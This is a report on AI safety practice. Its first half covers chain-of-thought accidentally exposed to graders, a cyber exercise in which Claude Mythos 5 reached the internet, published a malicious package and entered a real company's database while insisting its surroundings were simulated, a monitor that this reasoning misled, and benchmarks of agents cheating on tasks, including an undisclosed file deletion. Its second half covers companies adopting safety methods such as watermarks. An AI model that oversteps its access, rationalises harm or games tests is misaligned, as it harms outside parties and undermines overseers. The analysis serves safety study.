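The damaged run was small and did not belong to any production model, so it doesn't show that a Gemini model on the market hides its shortcuts. But similar errors have affected Anthropic's commercial models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4.6 had already had a smaller error of the same kind near the end of its training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing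 the smaller error.

OpenAI had this problem too. In some of the training for its recent models, the language models that graded the work could see the reasoning. OpenAI investigated and found evidence that its ability to monitor the models had not suffered. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly supports that conclusion.

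OpenAI's and Google's results are compatible. A grader with access to the reasoning may still base its score almost entirely on the finished work, while the penalty in Google's run directly discouraged the model from discussing shortcuts. The amount of damage probably depends on how strongly and for how long the reasoning affects the reward.

In Osborne and colleagues' terms for safety practice, the companies had the right aim and a suitable rule, but their software did not follow the rule. More research on why the rule is right would not have helped, but an automatic check that no grader receives the model's reasoning might have. The check would have taken far fewer resources than discovering the error after several models had been trained.

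### A closed exercise with an open connection

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests failed because of another faulty assumption. Before releasing a model, the company measures how well the model can break into computers, using "capture the flag" exercises in which it has to find secret information on a fictional company's system. The models run without the safeguards in customers' versions because the tests are meant to measure what the models can do. This is acceptable only if the exercise cannot reach anyone else's computers.

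In exercises built by one outside partner, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and in July 2026 reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Its search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

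In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that examine new packages. One of these machines leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

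Throughout the run, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this in July, but withdrew that interpretation by September after further experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces probably real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as such. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the possible harm.

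In another experiment, the researchers replayed parts of the run and inserted a safety reminder to attack only the systems named in the task.

| The model's own turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The full run lasted 1,881 actions. In a test of a few turns, the reminder would have looked like a good protection, although its effect had more than halved after three turns. The averaging probe on Gemini had a similar weakness with long inputs.

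Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it analysed in depth, and that the classifiers guarding autonomous work in its coding product would have blocked two. Customers were therefore probably better protected than the testers. But a new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. This weakness in monitors that accept a model's explanation is hard to find with a demonstrator whose model doesn't explain its actions.

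Keeping the exercise offline would have prevented these four incidents, but not the one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

None of Anthropic's pre-release audits had indicated behaviour this serious. The company had never tested models in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, as it was this time, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they believed the targets were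 real.

More generally, Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build tests that show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest thing to a safety case for the company's models. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intend, rests on eight claims. Four of these are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that their known faults should do little harm, that severe unknown faults are unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave. Anthropic lists test awareness as a limitation because it may be more common than the company believes.

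METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

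A robot arm with a very weak motor can't hurt anyone, so a factory owner can call the cell safe without knowing whether the controller works. Years without an injury would be little evidence that the controller works, and the owner would need new evidence once someone fitted a stronger motor. AI companies likewise need new evidence for their safety measures when they release more capable models, which they do every few months.

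Jurkovic and colleagues found that the evidence didn't justify relying on the safeguards. They did not show that the safeguards fail, and better evidence might still justify relying on them. Part of their doubt came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who judged the safeguards from published documents alone would therefore have been too optimistic, at least in this case.

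Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's review.

METR had much better access for a second review, which dealt with the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Evaluators with access to internal data can dispute a specific judgement like this one, whereas a reader of the public version could only accept or distrust it.

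### Cheating rates at different companies

METR's reviews cover one company. Comparisons between companies are rarer because each developer chooses its own tests and reports them in its own way. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same tests on models from many developers. One of its measures is how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models.

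Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
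|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may apply alignment techniques that some of the other developers neglect. But the developer explains only part of the variation, since Google has one Gemini model near the top of this table and another at the bottom. The two belong to different generations, and Google may have trained them very differently. The tracker measures behaviour and can't identify which technique, if any, produced it.

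Small differences between scores mean little, because a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not for the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7.

How often models cheat also depends heavily on their instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions, and checked each of the 1,518 runs for cheating. The overall rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when the instructions told them not to. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. How careful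 a developer looks could therefore depend on test instructions that customers may never use.

Test awareness could also distort the ranking, as peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests. If some models recognise Gray Swan's scenarios more readily than others, that may partly explain their low scores. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but outsiders therefore can't judge how realistic they are.

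Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, discusses the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. This is plausible, and Mythos 5 went to great lengths to complete what was only an exercise. But nobody seems to have compared the tracker's scores with how often the same models cheat for paying customers, which is what a buyer would want to know.

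Gray Swan says it tests each new release and publishes every result. If it keeps the scenarios comparable, the tracker could show within a year or two whether a developer's low rate holds from one model to the next.

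## Commercial decisions: why firms adopt, withhold or drop working safety methods

A ranking like Gray Swan's shows how models behave, but not why one company uses a safety technique that another leaves out. Often the technique may not work well enough. Other reasons are easier to see in methods that had already worked when a company or government decided whether to adopt or drop them, such as an invisible mark in AI-written text, a seat-belt device that kept a car from starting, and two automatic braking systems for cars.

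### What a company weighs

A company will usually adopt a safety method if

avoided losses + avoided penalties + extra sales > cost + delay + lost users

The losses on the left are only those the company would pay itself. Suppose injuries on a manufacturer's packaging machines do £10 million of harm a year. Workers, their families and the health service bear most of this, and the manufacturer pays £1 million in compensation. A new controller would prevent half the injuries, saving the manufacturer £500,000, and would bring in £200,000 from customers who want safer machines. If the sensors, the delay and the customers who dislike the controller cost £1 million in total, the manufacturer would lose £300,000 a year by adopting it, even though it would prevent £5 million of harm.

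Better engineering could change this decision. A controller that prevented every injury would save the manufacturer £1 million in compensation, enough to justify fitting it. A £400,000 fine for leaving out the existing controller would also change the decision, as would a law that made the manufacturer pay a larger share of the harm. The FDA's request for safety cases from pump makers similarly gave them more reason to adopt safety methods.

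### Two companies that wait for each other

How many users a company loses by adopting a safety method depends on whether its competitors adopt it too. Suppose two chatbot companies each earn £100 million a year, and a safety method would cost each of them £5 million. If both adopt it, the public trusts chatbots more and each earns an extra £10 million. If only one adopts it, trust doesn't improve, and that company loses £15 million of business to the other because some users dislike the method. The table shows one company's earnings in millions of pounds.

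| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | 105 | 80 |
| Company does not adopt | 115 | 100 |

The company earns more by not adopting, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so neither adopts and each earns £100 million, although both would earn £105 million if they both adopted. Promising each other to adopt wouldn't help much, because either could earn £115 million by breaking the promise while the other kept it. A penalty of more than £20 million for not adopting would make adoption the better choice in every case.

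If only £3 million of business moved, a company that held out while its rival adopted would earn £103 million, less than the £105 million it would earn by adopting too. Each company would therefore adopt if it trusted the other to do the same. But a company that adopted alone would earn only £92 million, so both might still wait. A joint announcement could be enough to get them to adopt. Whether an industry needs a law or only a joint announcement therefore depends partly on how many users would leave.

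### Google tests a watermark on its users

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which lets a detector estimate whether the model wrote a passage. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google's version, SynthID-Text. It picks each token in a small tournament:

1. A secret key and the last few tokens give every possible next token a series of scores, each 0 or 1.
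2. The model draws several candidates according to their usual probabilities.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through. Chance decides ties.
4. Each later round uses the next score in the series, until one token is left.

A detector with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. If the tournament has one round and the model always chooses between two equally likely words, it draws the same word twice half the time, and the score then averages 0.5. When it draws both words, the winner averages 0.75. The whole text therefore averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 without the watermark.

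In a 200-word passage, the detector could flag any text with at least 117 ones. It would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts and catch about 89% of marked ones. In a 20-word passage, with the same limit on false alarms, it would catch fewer than one in ten marked texts. Code is also difficult to mark, because often only one token is correct and the key cannot affect the choice.

Google had to fit the watermark into a system that already used speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues developed two ways to combine the methods. One keeps the watermark easy to detect but may slow the service, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken detection. It would have been much harder to persuade the engineers who run Gemini to adopt a watermark that worked only with ordinary sampling.

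The company then served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary answers. It found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses and put the watermark into Gemini. At first, the watermark covered only some ways of accessing Gemini. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash through the developer API, which agrees with Google's statement that it had introduced the watermark on the web and in the app.

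This was a good test of whether the watermark made answers worse. It couldn't show how users would react to learning that Gemini marks their text, because they rated the answers, not the watermarking policy.

### OpenAI keeps its watermark back

Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's internal documents. In April 2023, a worldwide survey that OpenAI had commissioned found four-to-one support for a tool to detect AI text. But when OpenAI asked ChatGPT users, 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark "and a rival didn't".

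That last question is worded like the two-company example, so its results don't show how many users would leave if every chatbot had a watermark. People also overstate in surveys what they will do, and using a product less is different from giving it up. Still, a company that expected even a small part of this loss would have had a strong reason to wait. Willison adds that a watermark from only one company would achieve little, since a determined cheat could use another company's model.

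OpenAI did not mention the survey in its public explanation, an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. The company called its watermark highly accurate but "trivial to circumvent", for example by having another model reword the text. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and that even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them at ChatGPT's scale.

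These objections are reasonable, and a company can hold them sincerely while also worrying about its users. The documents can't show which reason mattered more in 2024. OpenAI's actions when the law changed are more informative.

### The EU makes marking compulsory

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). About 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

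Of the companies that had not watermarked text before, Anthropic was the first to start. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text for all new Claude models worldwide, because the company had no lasting way to limit it by region. OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex mark text by default only in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch the watermark on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

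The law led OpenAI to act, but only as far as it applied. In its October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, the company gives compliance with the AI Act as the purpose. By contrast, OpenAI had put Google's SynthID on images in May, before the duty began, although it knew the duty was coming. CREATe, a research centre in Glasgow, mentions a similar Californian law. That law took effect on the same day as Article 50, but its marking duty covers images, video and audio, not text.

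For nearly two months after Anthropic announced a text watermark on new models, its largest competitor had none, a situation close to the one in OpenAI's survey question. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a report that dozens of people had posted about cancelling. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to recognise AI-written work. Anthropic said it had seen no rise in cancellations.

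That statement came only from the company and within days of the announcement, so it can't rule out a slower loss. But a loss close to 30% would have been hard to miss. OpenAI may well have gone without watermarking for two or three years because of a risk much smaller than the survey suggested.

Companies now mark the text their models generate, but it is less clear that anyone can detect the marks. OpenAI's detector, which has a target of 1% false alarms, finds about 80% of marked psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short answers, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. At the 80% rate, the detector flags 80 of these and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about nine flags in ten are correct. If the students who used ChatGPT change a quarter of the words, detection falls to 17%. The detector then flags only 17 of their answers and still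 wrongly flags 9 others, which is about a third of all flags.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The watermark changed prose no more than an ordinary second attempt at the same answer would. On programming problems, one model solved 60.7% with the watermark and 63.8% without it, while the other showed no measurable loss. But the detector was hardly better than guessing on code, with an area under the curve of 0.55 to 0.57, and it caught only 39% of 200-token prose passages.

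Code seems to carry almost no usable watermark. This seems a larger problem than the main complaint from critics of Anthropic's watermark, that it would spoil Claude's code. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check how well the watermark works in Claude's code, because Anthropic hasn't released matched answers with and without it or disclosed its settings. A fine for not marking output gives a company a good reason to mark it, but much less reason to make the marks easy to find.

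### The car that would not start

A legal duty removes firms' fear of losing customers to a competitor, but customers can still object to the method itself. In 1974 American drivers objected to the seat-belt interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had fastened their belts. A federal rule required either the interlock or automatic protection such as air bags. Few carmakers were ready to sell air bags, so nearly all new cars had the interlock.

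It worked. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, observed drivers in several cities. About 59% wore a belt in 1974 models, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45%. If all drivers were equally likely to crash and wore both belts, the interlock would have cut deaths by about 16%:

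1 − (1 − 0.45 × 0.59) / (1 − 0.45 × 0.28) ≈ 0.16

But a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could also keep the car from starting, and faulty interlocks stranded drivers who had fastened their belts. Many owners disconnected the device or fastened the belt behind their backs. In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks and limited compulsory buzzers to eight seconds.

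The interlock inconvenienced drivers on every trip but helped them only in a crash, which most of them would never have. They couldn't avoid it by buying a different new car, so they complained to Congress. A mandate can solve the problem in the two-company example and still fail because too many people dislike what it imposes.

Belt use rose later. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts, other states followed, and national use is now above 90%. The belt itself had hardly changed. Drivers evidently accepted a small risk of a fine more readily than a car that would not start, but the laws also had decades to take effect and the support of large publicity campaigns.

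### Braking systems that drivers barely notice

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Mercedes-Benz and other carmakers began selling it in the mid-1990s, so NHTSA had years of crash records to examine when it considered a mandate. It compared vehicles with and without the system and estimated that the system prevented 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. In 2007 the agency required the system on all new light vehicles by September 2011.

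Before stability control became mandatory, carmakers already fitted it to more than a quarter of new vehicles. NHTSA estimated that adding it to a vehicle with anti-lock brakes would cost $111, and expected the mandate to save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year once every vehicle had the system. Drivers had little reason to object, because the system intervenes only when the car starts to slide.

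By contrast, twenty carmakers with nearly all of the American market promised in 2016 to make automatic emergency braking standard by late 2022, and they largely kept the promise. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino, also of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with the system had 50% fewer rear-end crashes than the same models without it, and 56% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. The carmakers' case resembles the version of the two-company example in which a joint announcement is enough because few customers move.

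A promise to fit automatic emergency braking leaves open how well it must perform. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Existing systems needed improvement in the dark. A later study by Cicchino had found that braking for pedestrians prevented 27% of pedestrian crashes overall but had no clear effect on unlit roads at night. The rule gave large manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Their trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that available technology couldn't reliably meet the standard. No car now on sale in America has to meet it. The EU has required emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024, and its rules for pedestrians and cyclists apply to all new cars from July 2026.

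The carmakers that had voluntarily adopted the brake opposed a stricter version of it. Cost may be part of the reason, but a brake that works at higher speeds must be triggered from further away, and the car could then brake for things that are not in its path. Uber's engineers had tried to avoid the same problem with their one-second delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

An AI company's promise to pause is harder to judge than a brake because nobody has data on what it prevents. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Under this policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with the constitutional classifiers switched on because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds for dangerous abilities.

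In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version of the policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular risk reports, including the one METR later reviewed.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the strongest models. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. It also found it harder than expected to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

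The argument has the same structure as the case in the top right cell of the table, where a company adopts alone and earns 80. Since the harm from an unsafe model could reach everyone, a lone pause might also do little for safety. But any developer can make this argument about the others, and Anthropic is one of the competitors that other companies point to. A promise to pause is mainly useful when keeping it is expensive. Rivals have little reason to rely on the promise if the company can withdraw it when they don't follow.

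Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. Later criticism was much harsher. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that a Center for AI Safety statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers, who also cited the February decision, counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

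European regulators have taken a position between the company and its critics. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports on a July meeting about "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors have begun to do so. The EU's AI Office said companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures.

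In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

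The report doesn't establish how many employees hold this view, or whether they are right. But it does make a third choice more realistic, which is to keep developing a model without releasing it. The company would lose sales, but it could still use the model to write code and speed up research, so it would give up much less than by pausing. Internal use would protect customers from the model's mistakes, though an agent that escapes its test environment could still harm people outside the company. A company under competitive pressure might choose internal use for commercial reasons even if a pause were safer.

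### Weighing the explanations

Expense and delay explain surprisingly little in these cases. SynthID-Text adds almost no delay, and stability control cost about as much as a set of floor mats and a tank of petrol. But this sample favours methods that add little of either, because more demanding ones often disappear before anyone has to make a public decision about them. Constitutional classifiers might have disappeared this way if Anthropic hadn't sharply reduced the computation they need.

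Competition is a better-supported explanation. OpenAI's survey measured the fear of losing users to a rival, and the company introduced its watermark only where the law also applied to its rivals. Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for changing its policy. Both companies, however, were describing losses they expected, not losses they had suffered, and the small number of cancellations reported for Claude suggests that such expectations can be too pessimistic.

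There is less evidence that liability decided any of these cases. It may have contributed to OpenAI's refusal to open its text detector to the public, since a student wrongly accused because of the detector might blame the company. But OpenAI gives missed watermarks and false alarms as its reasons, and these would matter even if nobody could sue. Liability was more plausibly an obstacle for the opioid interlock, because devices from several manufacturers would have been used on the same patient.

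Every carmaker had to install the seat-belt interlock, so its interference with ordinary trips explains its failure better than cost or competition does. Engineers who pass over formal methods similarly complain that the tools disrupt their work. Google dealt with this problem of fit before launch by adapting its watermark to speculative sampling. Stability control and emergency braking required almost no effort from the driver.

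Doubts about a method can also be justified, even when they suit the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that people could easily remove its watermark, and its own figures in 2026 confirmed that modest editing defeats most detection. It still marked text in Europe once the law required it, so those doubts can't have been its only reason for waiting. They did affect how it introduced the watermark, because OpenAI would have had less reason to keep the detector from teachers and publishers if it had trusted it fully.
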